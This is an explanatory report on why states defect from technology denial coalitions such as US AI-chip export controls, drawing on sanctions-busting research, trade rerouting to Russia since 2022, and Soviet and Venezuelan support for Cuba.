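# Why third-party states defect from technology denial coalitions and what keeps them in

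## What a denial coalition is and what counts as defection

A technology denial coalition is a group of states that agree to keep certain goods, services or know-how from another state. The best-known example is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted strategic exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Suppliers of nuclear material coordinate their exports in a similar way. Since October 2022 the United States has been trying to coordinate similar restrictions, aimed mainly at China, on the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the machines that make those chips.

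These coalitions tend to leak because the customer will often pay more once most suppliers stop selling. A state that can sell, repair, re-export or host what the others withhold can earn money or political credit. Researchers have studied this mostly in economic sanctions, asking why some governments take the opportunity and what persuades others not to.

The sender is the state that leads the effort to deny a technology, and the target is the state it seeks to deny. A third-party state is any other state whose cooperation matters. It may belong to the coalition, as the Netherlands does for chipmaking machines, or stand outside it. A third-party state defects when its conduct gives the target what the coalition withholds, whether its government openly refuses to cooperate, enforces its rules loosely or lets traders keep supplying the target.

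### Changing behaviour and slowing a capability

Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* defines economic sanctions as restrictions on commerce with foreign states, firms or individuals that policy makers impose "to compel a change in their behavior". The target can therefore end them, at least in principle, by giving way. Giving way usually doesn't end technology denial. The Diplomat's *Why US Export Control Policy Matters* (2020) uses the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between "brute force" and coercion, classing export controls as the first and sanctions as the second. A government that controls exports generally wants to hold back the target's defence and civilian technology, whatever the target does next.

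Success then means a gap in capability. According to *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the main goal of US controls since as early as the 1970s has been to stay at least one generation ahead in militarily significant technology. This goal allows a lot of trade. According to CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, the US for several decades sold older technology while keeping adversaries a generation or two behind and dependent on American suppliers. CNAS adds that this worked while adversaries could not develop their own alternatives, and that China now can.

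Export controls and sanctions overlap. Kerr and Casey's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the United States also uses export controls against countries under its sanctions. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) cites Representative Jonathan Bingham's 1979 argument that export controls can send signals and influence behaviour much as sanctions do, though the journal still regards a military edge as their core purpose. PBS's *What Are Economic Sanctions* notes that discussions of sanctions often leave out general export controls because they are not punitive. The same legal instrument can therefore serve to preserve a military edge or to influence another state's behaviour, and the sender itself may be unsure which it intends.

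How well the sanctions evidence applies to technology denial depends on what a study measured. Early examined ninety-six episodes of US sanctions between 1950 and 2002, looking at which third-party states increased their trade with the target and whether the United States achieved its political goal. His findings about third-party states should apply fairly well. A trader in Dubai who supplied Iran and a trader in Southeast Asia who supplies a Chinese AI firm both earn a margin because other sellers have left, and in both places the government has to decide how closely to monitor the trade.

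Findings about whether sanctions succeed are harder to apply to technology denial. A target might never concede anything and still end up years behind, which would count as a failure in a study of sanctions and as a success for the coalition. Leaks also do different damage. Extra trade relieves a sanctioned economy roughly in proportion to its volume. Chips behave somewhat like this, since a target with more of them can train more models, but know-how does not, because later enforcement cannot undo what the target's engineers have learned about building a machine. Sanctions targets such as Cuba and Iran could do little to punish a country that sided with Washington, while China can do a good deal, so results from weaker targets probably understate the harm a third party risks by complying.

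### Why chips and chipmaking tools, and what a licence does

Denial is only worth attempting where few states could supply the target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI chips resemble enriched uranium in this respect. Few companies can produce the processors that run the most advanced models, the supply chain behind them is long and centralised, and the amount of computing power, or compute, goes a long way towards determining what an AI system can do. Chips are also physical, so officials can count them and inspect the buildings that hold them, which they can't do with an algorithm. The paper proposes controls mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, a more modest aim than slowing China, but these features matter for both. Chipmaking tools have the same features in a stronger form, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes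 the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. A stage of production with so few suppliers is a chokepoint. Physical goods can still be hard to control, though, and a valuable cargo of chips takes up very little room. In October 2026 Malaysian customs seized $12 million worth of AI chips inside just 30 servers, or about $400,000 a server (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*).

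The usual instrument of denial is a licence requirement, which obliges a seller to get the government's permission before shipping. Its effect depends on how officials treat the applications. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy on Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for sales to China with case-by-case review. The exporter still needed a licence. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, it also had to certify that supply in the United States was sufficient, that a third party in the United States had tested the goods, and that it had checked its customers and guarded against remote access. Changes like this alter the standard that third parties have to observe.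 A government that kept turning away Chinese buyers of these chips after the change had a stricter policy than the United States.

A licence requirement can depend on the buyer as well as the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence even if it operates outside China. Through the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Hendrycks et al. would also require each application to name the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer, so that officials could compare what they find in an inspection with the declared inventory.

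### Six ways to defect

The most visible form of defection is open refusal. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his government opposed the reach of the MATCH Act, a US bill that would make allies tighten their controls on China or face American restrictions on their chipmaking equipment. If the bill became law, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, relays this account from Bloomberg and Reuters. *US bid to extend China tech curbs* (Chen, 2026), in the same newspaper, reports that the Dutch prime minister later called the bill "extremely unwise". The refusal is limited, since ASML already faces curbs on selling its advanced machines to China, and the Dutch government broke no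 promise by rejecting a step it had never agreed to. For Washington, though, the result is the same as if it had, because China can keep buying the equipment that existing curbs don't cover.

Continued servicing is easier to overlook than new sales. The bill would also cover maintenance of ASML's immersion deep ultraviolet machines, which print circuits using ultraviolet light and a film of water. These machines need spare parts and visiting engineers for years after the sale. A country that stops new sales but keeps doing repairs lets the target continue production on the machines it already owns.

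Backfilling means selling the target a substitute for what another supplier has stopped selling. Cuba under the US embargo is the standard example. *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies*, Early's essay in Cato Unbound, lists Japan, Britain, Spain, Canada and France among the American allies whose commerce helped the Castro government hold out. Their firms did not need to match American goods exactly, because an adequate substitute was enough in a market without American competitors.

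A government can also keep rules on its books and do little to apply them. Lax enforcement is hard to prove, as a recent case in Malaysia suggests. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister said his government was not investigating the local arm of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company accused of diverting AI chips to China, because it had neither credible evidence nor a formal foreign request. Three days later the ministry said it had cleared nobody and was checking with customs whether chips had left the country (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). An agency that waits for a foreign request will find less than one that investigates on its own initiative, but agencies that are short of staff ordinarily wait too.

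In tolerated transshipment, officials in a third country let goods pass through on their way to the target. Early describes a case from 2012, when Iran, cut off from international banking, sold natural gas to Turkey for lira, kept the money in Turkish bank accounts and used it to buy gold. Between July and August, Turkish gold exports to the United Arab Emirates, a military ally of the United States since 1994, rose from $7 million to $1.9 billion. Couriers carried much of the gold in hand luggage, within the legal limit of fifty kilograms per visitor, and it could then go by sea from Dubai to Iran. Everyone involved in Dubai appears to have followed local customs law, which is one reason toleration is hard to act against.

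The newest form involves no shipment to the target. A Chinese company can rent processing power in a data centre abroad and use it over the internet to train a model. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained a model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, which relays the allegation, explains that such renting was mostly legal at the time because US rules covered the movement of goods. Many Chinese firms had therefore settled on training their models overseas and running them at home. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was mapping the practice by August. In mid-November The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity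 abroad before Washington closed the gap.

Washington acted within days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies above a set total of processing power, which counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, and operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Until 19 November 2026, then, a state that hosted this business was giving Chinese developers computing power that the United States had not yet moved to withhold in that form.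 Whether to call that defection is partly a matter of judgement.

### Defection by a state and diversion by firms

Governments rarely sell controlled goods themselves. Early finds that private firms and traders carry out most of the trade that undercuts sanctions, and that governments contribute by protecting or encouraging them. It is therefore useful to distinguish a state's defection from diversion, which is the movement of controlled goods to the target by firms or smugglers, with or without the state's knowledge. The difference depends on what officials knew and how hard they tried to stop it, which outsiders can't observe directly.

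The evidence on Malaysia points both ways. Police have been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub or worked through local proxy companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). Since July 2025 the government has required a permit before American AI chips can leave the country, and customs made the October seizure. These actions suggest that the state is trying to stop diversion. But Teoh reports that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose who uses them, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion of approved investment in the first half of 2026, or 43.9% of the total, up from 0.4% in 2021. Investment on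 that scale gives the government a reason not to look closely for diversion, but does not prove that it chose not to.

The sender's own conduct also makes it harder to tell whether a third party has defected. Singapore's authorities, who had investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025, said they had received little information or help from their American counterparts. If the sender holds the evidence and does not share it, it is harder to infer the third party's intentions from weak enforcement.

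The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because of the risk of diversion there, but exempts companies that have American parents and meet reporting requirements. The requirement applies without any finding that the five governments did something wrong. The Commerce Department also says it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower standing in the US export control system and blacklisting the foreign parties involved. To use those penalties, Washington would have to decide what counts as toleration, which will probably depend on how a government responds to good evidence of evasion.

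### When a third party complies

In a simple model, a government chooses between complying and defecting. If it complies, it gains some security and can expect whatever benefit the sender promised to members, but suffers the target's retaliation. If it defects, it earns a profit, but if the defection is detected, it loses the member benefit and may also face a penalty. The table defines the terms, with illustrative values in arbitrary units.

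| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| V | The third party's own security gain from complying | 2 |
| B | Member benefit it would lose | 12 |
| c | Chance that the sender delivers B | 0.8 |
| F | Penalty for defecting | 15 |
| k | Chance that the sender imposes the penalty | 0.8 |
| G | Profit from defecting | 10 |
| R | The target's retaliation for compliance | 4 |
| q | Chance that defection is detected | 0.5 or 0.7 |

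Complying is worth V + cB − R. Defecting is worth G + (1 − q)cB − qkF, because the state keeps the expected benefit only if nobody catches it. Setting the first expression at least equal to the second and cancelling cB gives the condition for compliance:

V + q(cB + kF) ≥ G + R

With the values in the table, cB is 9.6 and kF is 12, so the state stands to lose 21.6 if it is detected. The right-hand side is 14. When the chance of detection, q, is 0.5, the left-hand side is 2 + 10.8 = 12.8, so the state defects. When q is 0.7, the left-hand side is about 17.1, so the state complies. The state switches from defecting to complying at a q of about 0.56.

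The detection term, q, multiplies both the benefit and the penalty, so a sender that cannot see what happens gains little from a generous offer or a severe threat. q has to cover finding a chip in the wrong place, tracing it back through the third country, and holding the government there responsible. The ambiguity in Malaysia matters for the last two steps.

Open refusal is certain to be detected, so q is 1. The left-hand side then rises to 23.6, and a state with these numbers would never refuse openly. A state that does must expect a larger profit or harsher retaliation, or else doubt that the sender will do what it says. If c and k both fall to 0.4, the left-hand side is 12.8 even with q at 1, and open refusal becomes the better choice. The Dutch position would fit either explanation.

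V is less certain than the other terms because it depends on what everyone else does. A state gains security from withholding a technology only if the target can't get it elsewhere. If another supplier fills the gap, V may drop to zero, which would raise the probability of detection needed to keep the state compliant from about 0.56 to about 0.65, so one defection can lead to another.

The member benefit might be access to chips through a body such as Pax Silica, the US-led grouping of states around the AI supply chain, and for Malaysia the profit from defecting would include some part of the data-centre boom. The model treats the government as a single actor weighing these gains and losses, although they fall on different people. A possible penalty can also do harm before it is imposed. In the week before the November rule appeared, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals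 for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled while lenders waited for clarity from Washington.

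## Defection for commercial gain

The profit from defecting, G, rises in practice with each supplier that leaves the target's market, although it looks fixed in the model above. A coalition that recruits well therefore also raises the profit available to the states it has not recruited. Much of the research on sanctions busting, meaning trade or aid above normal levels that offsets the sanctions, is about which states take that profit.

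### How scarcity turns into pressure on governments

In a hypothetical example, an industrial pump costs $100 on the world market. The main producers stop selling to the target country, and the price there rises to $150. A trader in a third country can still buy the pump for $100. If freight, paperwork and legal risk add $20, the trader keeps $30 on a sale that used to earn almost nothing. Competition among traders will shrink this margin over time, though each new member of the coalition widens it again.

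The traders best placed to profit from defection already deal with the target. Golub (2020), drawing on Bryan Early, explains why in *Improving Analyses of Sanctions Busting*. A firm in the target country that loses its American supplier has to find another, and because searching costs money, it turns to the countries where its trade links are deepest. Sellers there have working contracts and know which bank will handle the payment. Golub adds that firms from sanctioning countries sometimes shift operations abroad and route their trade through third states, so part of the profit can go to companies that the sanctioning state thought it had restrained.

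Firms that sell to the target would lose a lot if their government joined the sanctions, while any security gain from joining is spread thinly over the whole population. The firms therefore have good reason to lobby against joining, and the government can easily grant their request because it only has to do nothing. Early (2009) argues in his doctoral dissertation, *Trading with Sanctioned States*, that commercial interests of this kind tend to win when they conflict with a government's security interests.

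The rival explanation is that governments act on security interests, helping their friends and weakening their enemies. If so, the sender's allies should comply, the target's allies should help it, and states in conflict with the target should welcome the harm to it. The two explanations often predict the same behaviour, but they differ on allies of the sender that trade heavily with the target, and much of the statistical argument has been about these countries.

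### Early's tests

In *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, Early (2009) tested commercial and security explanations for why third-party states bust sanctions, using 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990 and a new measure to identify the busters. Commercial factors predicted sanctions-busting well, and security factors less well. Contrary to his own intuition, close allies of the sender were more likely than other states to bust its sanctions.

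He argues that Washington has less leverage over its allies because it values its defence pacts for other reasons and doesn't want to risk them over an ally's trade with the target. A firm that wants to supply the target safely will therefore prefer to operate from an ally's territory. In the model, an alliance lowers k, the chance that the sender imposes the penalty, but doesn't change G.

*Alliances and Trade with Sanctioned States* (Early 2012) narrowed the claim, arguing that the effect of an alliance depends on the target's share of the ally's total trade. Allies with little at stake cooperate, while those with a lot at stake use the alliance as cover and keep trading. Data from 96 episodes of US sanctions supported this argument, which implies that the allies easiest to recruit are the ones whose withdrawal the target will hardly notice. The target's own allies also traded more with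 it. According to Golub's account of the study, sanctions-busting was more common when the target and the third state were both democracies, and after the Cold War. It was less common when the two were in a military dispute and when the United States was much more powerful.

Across the 96 episodes in Early's 2015 book, sanctions were less likely to succeed when the target had a trade-based sanctions buster. Separately, sanctions did worse against targets whose foreign aid was growing and better against those whose aid was shrinking. Governments that send such aid usually have political motives. Trade-based busters tended to have large, open economies, to be near the target and to have traded with it before. Allies of the United States and allies of the target were both more likely to be among them.

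Some of the sanctions failure statistically linked to busting may instead come from the target's position, because sanctions busters are not distributed among targets at random. A target with a large, open neighbour has more ways to hold out even if that neighbour never increases its trade. The finding about who busts sanctions has a different weakness, which Golub criticised.

### Golub's objection

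Sanctions busting means trading with a target more than normal, so a test needs a baseline. Canada had a defence pact with the United States by 1950, ten years before Washington sanctioned Cuba. If Canada already traded more with Cuba than non-allied countries did before the sanctions, a study of only the sanctions years would count that trade as busting, even though Canada's trade had not changed. Golub argues that a variable explains busting only if its effect on trade differs when sanctions are in force.

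He tests this with a gravity model, the standard tool for predicting trade between two countries. By analogy with Newton's law, expected trade rises with the size of the two economies and falls with whatever separates them, such as distance, language or hostility. Leaving out most of the variables, his version looks like this:

expected trade = exp(size + bS + cA + dAS)

S is 1 in years when the United States sanctions the target and 0 otherwise. A is 1 if the third state has a defence pact with the United States and 0 otherwise. The pact adds c to the exponent in years without sanctions and c + d in years with them. The coefficient d on the interaction term, AS, measures how much the pact's effect changes under sanctions. A model without that term combines c and d into a single number.

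Golub gave each explanatory variable an interaction of this kind. He also gave every pair of countries its own baseline, so that the model compares Canada–Cuba trade with its own past. He used a Poisson model, which can handle pairs that trade nothing. The usual method takes the logarithm of trade, which is undefined at zero, so most studies drop those pairs and lose the cases where sanctions reduced trade the most. For example, the Bahamas depended on trade with Libya more than any other country did in the 1970s, but that trade shrank after the US sanctions of 1978 and was zero from 1988.

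His data cover 122 episodes of US sanctions between 1950 and 2006, with 71 targets and 199 third states. He split the data at the end of the Cold War. The table shows how much each variable's effect on total trade changes when sanctions are in force. The units are changes in the log of trade, so 0.17 is an increase of about 19%.

| Claim, most of them from Early | Golub, 1950–1991 | Golub, 1992–2006 |
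|---|---|---|
| US allies trade more than normal with the target | No significant change | Yes, by 0.17 for an ally with 1% of its trade at stake |
| The target's allies trade more than normal with it | No, they trade less (−0.22) | No significant change |
| States that depend more on the target trade more than normal | No significant change | No significant change |
| US power holds weaker states back | No significant change | No, weaker states trade more than normal |
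| Democracies keep democratic targets supplied | No, they trade less (−0.24) | No, they trade less (−0.14) |
| Military disputes with the target reduce busting | Only for imports from the target | No significant change |

Two of Early's findings hold up. US allies trade more than normal with sanctioned countries, and third states became more willing to bust US sanctions after the Cold War. But Golub finds the ally effect only from 1992 onwards, whereas Early's 2009 study reported it for 1950 to 1990, almost exactly the period in which Golub finds no effect. The two results may not directly contradict each other, because Early identified individual sanctions busters, while Golub estimated an average over more than 8,000 pairs of countries, which could miss a handful of heavy traders. Even so, Early's result for the Cold War is not safe to rely on without considering Golub's.

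The ally effect after 1992 is fairly large. For an ally with 1% of its trade at stake, the pact is associated with about 27% more trade with the target in normal years and 51% more under sanctions. (Golub reports 24.1% and 41.5%, reading logarithmic values as percentages.) Exports to the target, which a denial coalition aims to restrict, account for most of the increase, and imports from it show no significant effect. At the same 1%, the converted figures for exports are about 18% in normal years and 63% under sanctions.

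The evidence that allies defect is stronger than the evidence that they defect when the trade is worth enough to them. Golub concludes that sanctions busting by allies grows in proportion to what they would lose, and his estimates do rise with dependence. But the coefficient behind that rise is 0.81 with a standard error of 1.24, so the data are also consistent with no rise. The corresponding coefficient for exports is 1.52 with a standard error of 1.17, which is only slightly stronger evidence. His model does firmly support a gap between allies and other states that already exists at low levels of dependence.

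When Golub compared different pairs of countries with one another as well as with their own past, the ally effect held for exports but not for total trade. He also accepts that trade may lead to alliances instead of the other way round. The effect is also relative, so if an ally's trade with the target stayed level while everyone else's fell, the model would show the ally trading more than normal.

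### When third-country trade falls

Third countries' trade with a sanctioned state sometimes falls. Golub's review of earlier work cites Raul Caruso's 2003 study of the other G7 countries, which found that their trade with US targets rose under moderate US sanctions and fell under severe ones. For 1999, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott found that third-country trade often fell and rose almost as often, with rises especially under severe sanctions. The two results conflict on the effect of severity, and Golub does not resolve the conflict.

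Dizaji and Farzanegan (2024), in *The Impact of US Trade Sanctions on the Global Trade*, use a gravity model of 79 countries from 1980 to 2020 to estimate how US sanctions affect each target's total trade with countries other than the United States. Their coefficients imply that this trade is about 37% lower under a complete US export ban and about 39% lower under a complete import ban. Partial import sanctions are associated with a fall of about 13%. Partial export sanctions, the category closest to technology denial, have no significant effect on the total.

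They give several reasons why the target's trade with third countries might fall even when only the United States has imposed sanctions. Third-country firms fear American penalties, the target earns less and can afford fewer imports, and banks pull back from the whole region, which makes trade harder to finance. But their equation for trade with third countries includes only American sanctions, so if the EU or the UN imposed sanctions at the same time, the model would attribute their effect to the American ones.

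A target's total trade can fall even while a few states bust the sanctions. Early argues that sanctions push a target to build extensive ties with a small number of third parties, and a target can lose trade with fifty countries while gaining it with two. The lost volume still hurts the target under a general embargo, but a lower total does not help a coalition trying to deny the target a particular machine if one of those two partners can supply it.

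### The United Arab Emirates and Iran

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) became Iran's most widely recognised sanctions buster, even though its security interests should have made it one of the most reliable supporters of the US sanctions that began after the 1979 Iranian revolution. It was militarily weak, had an active dispute with Iran and relied on the United States for protection. According to Early, Iran annexed two strategically placed Gulf islands from the UAE in 1992, and the UAE responded by moving closer to Washington and signing a defence pact in 1994.

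Most of this trade ran through Dubai, one of the seven emirates. Dubai's business is re-export, importing goods to sell them on elsewhere, and free trade zones grew up there to serve it. Early finds signs of American goods among the UAE's re-exports to Iran. Early's book shows that American firms also used Dubai to get round their own government's rules. Dubai needed a port close to Iran, light regulation and merchants who already knew the Iranian market, but it did not need to manufacture the goods itself.

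The case fits the commercial explanation well but is weaker evidence that an alliance gives cover. The trading relationship formed between 1979 and 1994, before the defence pact existed, so the pact can't have created it. The record from 1995 to 2005 shows only that the pact did not stop it. To show that the alliance encouraged the trade, one would have to make the comparison Golub asks for and find that trade with Iran sped up after 1994 by more than the general growth of Dubai's re-exports can explain.

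The division inside the country probably mattered as well. Dubai's traders earned the money, while the defence pact protected the whole federation, and the federation would have had to confront its own commercial centre to enforce the American position. According to Early, the first real success in curbing the trade came from changes in US policy between 2006 and 2013, when Washington put more pressure on foreign firms and banks. The gold shipments of 2012 showed that the hub was still open even then.

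### Rerouted trade to Russia since 2022

The sanctions that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave researchers much better data. Golub had to work with yearly totals for all goods, but economists studying Russia have monthly customs records for thousands of products, so they can compare sanctioned goods with unsanctioned ones shipped to the same country in the same month. Most advanced economies also imposed sanctions together, so there were fewer countries where sanctions busting could happen. China and Turkey were the largest trading partners that stayed out.

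*The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) examines Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia, so goods that enter one member can move on to Russia with few checks. Exports from the EU and Britain to the three countries rose by between 50% and 252% after the sanctions began. To separate out any ordinary growth, the study uses triple differencing, which compares the months before and after the sanctions, these three countries and the rest of the world, and sanctioned goods and other goods.

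To illustrate the method with made-up numbers, suppose exports of ordinary goods to Armenia double because its economy is booming, while exports of sanctioned goods rise to 2.6 times their old level. Elsewhere, exports of both kinds grow at the same rate. The boom accounts for the doubling, so exports of sanctioned goods are 30% higher than the boom alone would explain (2.6 / 2 = 1.3). The actual estimate for the three countries was also 30%. Sanctioned and ordinary goods had followed similar trends before March 2022, so the difference probably does not reflect a trend already under way.

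If anything, the method's estimate is too low. Many Western firms left Russia voluntarily and stopped selling goods there that no government had restricted. Where traders sent those goods through Armenia instead, the method counts that trade in the comparison group and subtracts it.

*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024), a later paper by the same economists, extended the data to the end of 2023 and found a simpler method of evasion. A lorry leaves the EU with papers for Kyrgyzstan, drives into Russia, and never reaches Kyrgyzstan. The paper detected this by comparing the exports European countries recorded with the imports the destination countries recorded. The two figures had matched closely for years, but in 2022 the ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports for the three countries fell by more than 40 percentage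 points. Over $2 billion of goods went missing in each of the two years. The missing goods made up about half of the abnormal exports. The gap was wider for sanctioned goods than for others, by roughly 30% for industrial goods and 18% for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

These routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, the missing trade in those goods declined somewhat compared with other products. Chupilkin and colleagues think the growing threat of penalties on intermediaries also contributed to the decline, and they find less rerouting of products that normally depend on bank finance.

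Extra exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries came to only about 10% of the direct trade that Russia lost. For hundreds of products, though, the rerouted trade replaced a large part of the loss. Since weapons can depend on a few specific components, a coalition would learn more from the list of those products than from the overall figure.

Countries that had not joined the sanctions replaced much of the EU's lost trade with Russia. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, follows the trade to 2024 and estimates that the sanctions cut the EU's direct exports of the listed goods to Russia by 73%, and by 93% for the items of highest military priority, such as microelectronics and navigation equipment. Exports of the listed goods to Russia from Azerbaijan, Iran and Kazakhstan rose by 63%. For high-priority items, his coefficients imply that China's exports to Russia rose by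 about 74%, Turkey's about fourfold and India's nearly fivefold, relative to each country's sales of other goods and to other customers. The increases from the countries he studied offset about half of the drop in EU exports in 2022 and almost all of the further decline in 2023.

Ito then asks how much of this is re-export of European goods. For each product, he checks whether countries that imported more from the EU also exported more to Russia. A 1% rise in imports from the EU goes with a rise of only 0.02% to 0.04% in exports to Russia, although the link is stronger for high-priority goods in India and Turkey. He concludes that third countries were mostly acting as alternative suppliers, which this report calls backfilling.

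That conclusion probably understates re-export. A lorry that disappears in Russia never appears in Kazakhstan's customs records, so Ito's test can't link it to anything. He also doesn't study Armenia or Kyrgyzstan. He points out that trade statistics do not separate a country's own products from goods passing through it, so a Western component shipped onward from China can look like a Chinese export. Still, Chupilkin and colleagues, who do count the lost lorries, also conclude that China and Turkey play the larger role. Re-export will matter more for products with very few makers, such as the most advanced AI chips, because countries that can't produce a substitute can only pass on the original, as traders in Southeast Asia are accused of doing.

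*Dodging Trade Sanctions* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, 2025) separates evasion in military goods from general trade growth by comparing countries friendly to Russia with neutral ones. After the war began, the friendly countries were 20 percentage points more likely than the neutral ones to export such goods to Russia. This measures whether any trade happened, so it shows new routes opening but little about the volume of trade through them. It is also unclear whether friendliness reflects profit or politics, because countries on good terms with Moscow generally already traded more with it.

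Hong Kong is harder to assess because none of these studies estimates its role separately. *Are sanctions on strategic exports to Russia effective?* (2024), by the trade-credit insurer Atradius, lists it with mainland China among the third countries through which Russia still received billions of dollars' worth of dual-use goods. Chinese exporters also seem to use indirect routes. Chupilkin and colleagues find that China's exports of dual-use goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan grew 17 to 57 percentage points faster than its exports of ordinary goods there. China had not sanctioned Russia, so firms could legally have shipped those goods directly. This pattern suggests that some Chinese firms preferred not to appear as Russia's supplier.

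The later evidence is thinner. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* relays a report that shipments of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025. If that is right, traders in the region had adapted to the tighter rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected Russian buyers to need longer chains of intermediaries, or customs clearance in third countries, which would make their trade slower and more expensive. It also judged that no existing measure would stop re-exports completely. Even if every route stays open, the delays and added expense can still benefit a coalition that only wants to slow its target down.

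### Which firms step in

Firms in the same country often responded to the sanctions on Russia in opposite ways, which country totals don't show. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses bills of lading, which record who shipped what to whom, from large countries that had not sanctioned Russia. A Cato Institute research brief lists these as India, Mexico, Pakistan and Vietnam. Among firms operating there, those headquartered in a sanctioning country cut their exports of sanctioned products to Russia, while domestic firms increased theirs. Because the comparison is between firms in the same country, a general boom in, say, India's trade with Russia can't explain the difference.

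Li and colleagues find that compliance varied with firms' trade ties as well as their ownership. Firms that exported more to the sanctioning countries complied more, while firms that bought more of their inputs from those countries were more likely to reroute sanctioned products to Russia. A likely reason is that an exporter to Europe has customers it could lose, while a firm that buys European components has the restricted goods in stock. Western suppliers could cut such a buyer off, but they would first have to find out where the components went.

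According to the Cato Institute, Western-owned firms also found it harder than local ones to get funding for trade with Russia from banks in their home countries, and they withdrew further from trade in financially risky sectors. The sanctions therefore affected firms even in countries whose governments had refused to join, especially exporters with Western owners, customers or banks. Local firms without those ties had little reason to hold back and took over some of the business that the others gave up.

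## Defection for political reasons

Some governments support a sanctioned state at a loss, which the profit motive can't explain. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues called these patrons black knights. Early separates them from commercial sanctions busters by distinguishing aid, which always costs the giver money, from trade, which can be profitable. The test is therefore whether a third-party state loses or makes money by supporting the target. A government that sells oil to the target below the world price, or buys the target's sugar above the world price, is giving aid, even though customs officials record it as trade.

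Early argues that a government will bear the cost of defecting for political reasons only if it has a strong political stake in the dispute, has resources to spare and can't get the same result through profitable trade. Even then, the target's leader usually has to court it. These political defectors, known as black knights, should therefore be much rarer than states that defect for profit.

### Soviet and Venezuelan aid to Cuba

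In July 1960 President Eisenhower cut planned US purchases of Cuban sugar by 700,000 tons. Three days later the Soviet Union announced it would buy the same amount. According to Early's dissertation, the Soviet government at first agreed to pay only the world price, which was less than the Americans had been paying. It began to spend heavily after Fidel Castro publicly committed himself to Marxism-Leninism in 1961. Soviet aid came to about $365 million in 1966 and as much as $600 million a year by 1973. Early cites an estimate that it totaled $65 billion from 1960 to 1990.

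By the 1980s the Soviet Union's trade terms were so generous that Cuba bought sugar from other countries at market prices and resold it to the Soviets. Cuba also re-exported discounted Soviet oil, which in 1986 overtook sugar as its largest source of export income. No commercial partner would have kept this up. When the Soviet Union broke up, trade between the two countries fell from 8.7 billion pesos in 1990 to under 0.8 billion in 1992.

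Venezuela took over as Cuba's patron after Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. In 2000 he agreed to supply 53,000 barrels of oil a day on preferential terms in return for the services of Cuban doctors, teachers and sports coaches. By 2005 the concessions were worth an estimated $1.7 billion a year, more than the entire US aid budget for Latin America. Cuba had fallen $752 million behind on its payments by 2004, and Chávez's government showed little interest in collecting. CiberCuba's *The end of Venezuelan oil hits food security in Cuba hard* (2026) cites unattributed estimates of more than $35 billion in energy subsidies between 2003 and 2015.

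Barter makes the cost test harder to apply here. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Cuba and a possible loss of Venezuelan support*, Cuba sold Venezuela about $7.1 billion of services in 2014, mostly medical, and bought $5.2 billion of goods, mostly oil. On paper, Venezuela wasn't giving anything away, so any subsidy was in the price it credited for the doctors, and no open market set that price. The institute considers the arrangement hard to repeat with other countries, which suggests few other buyers would have paid as much.

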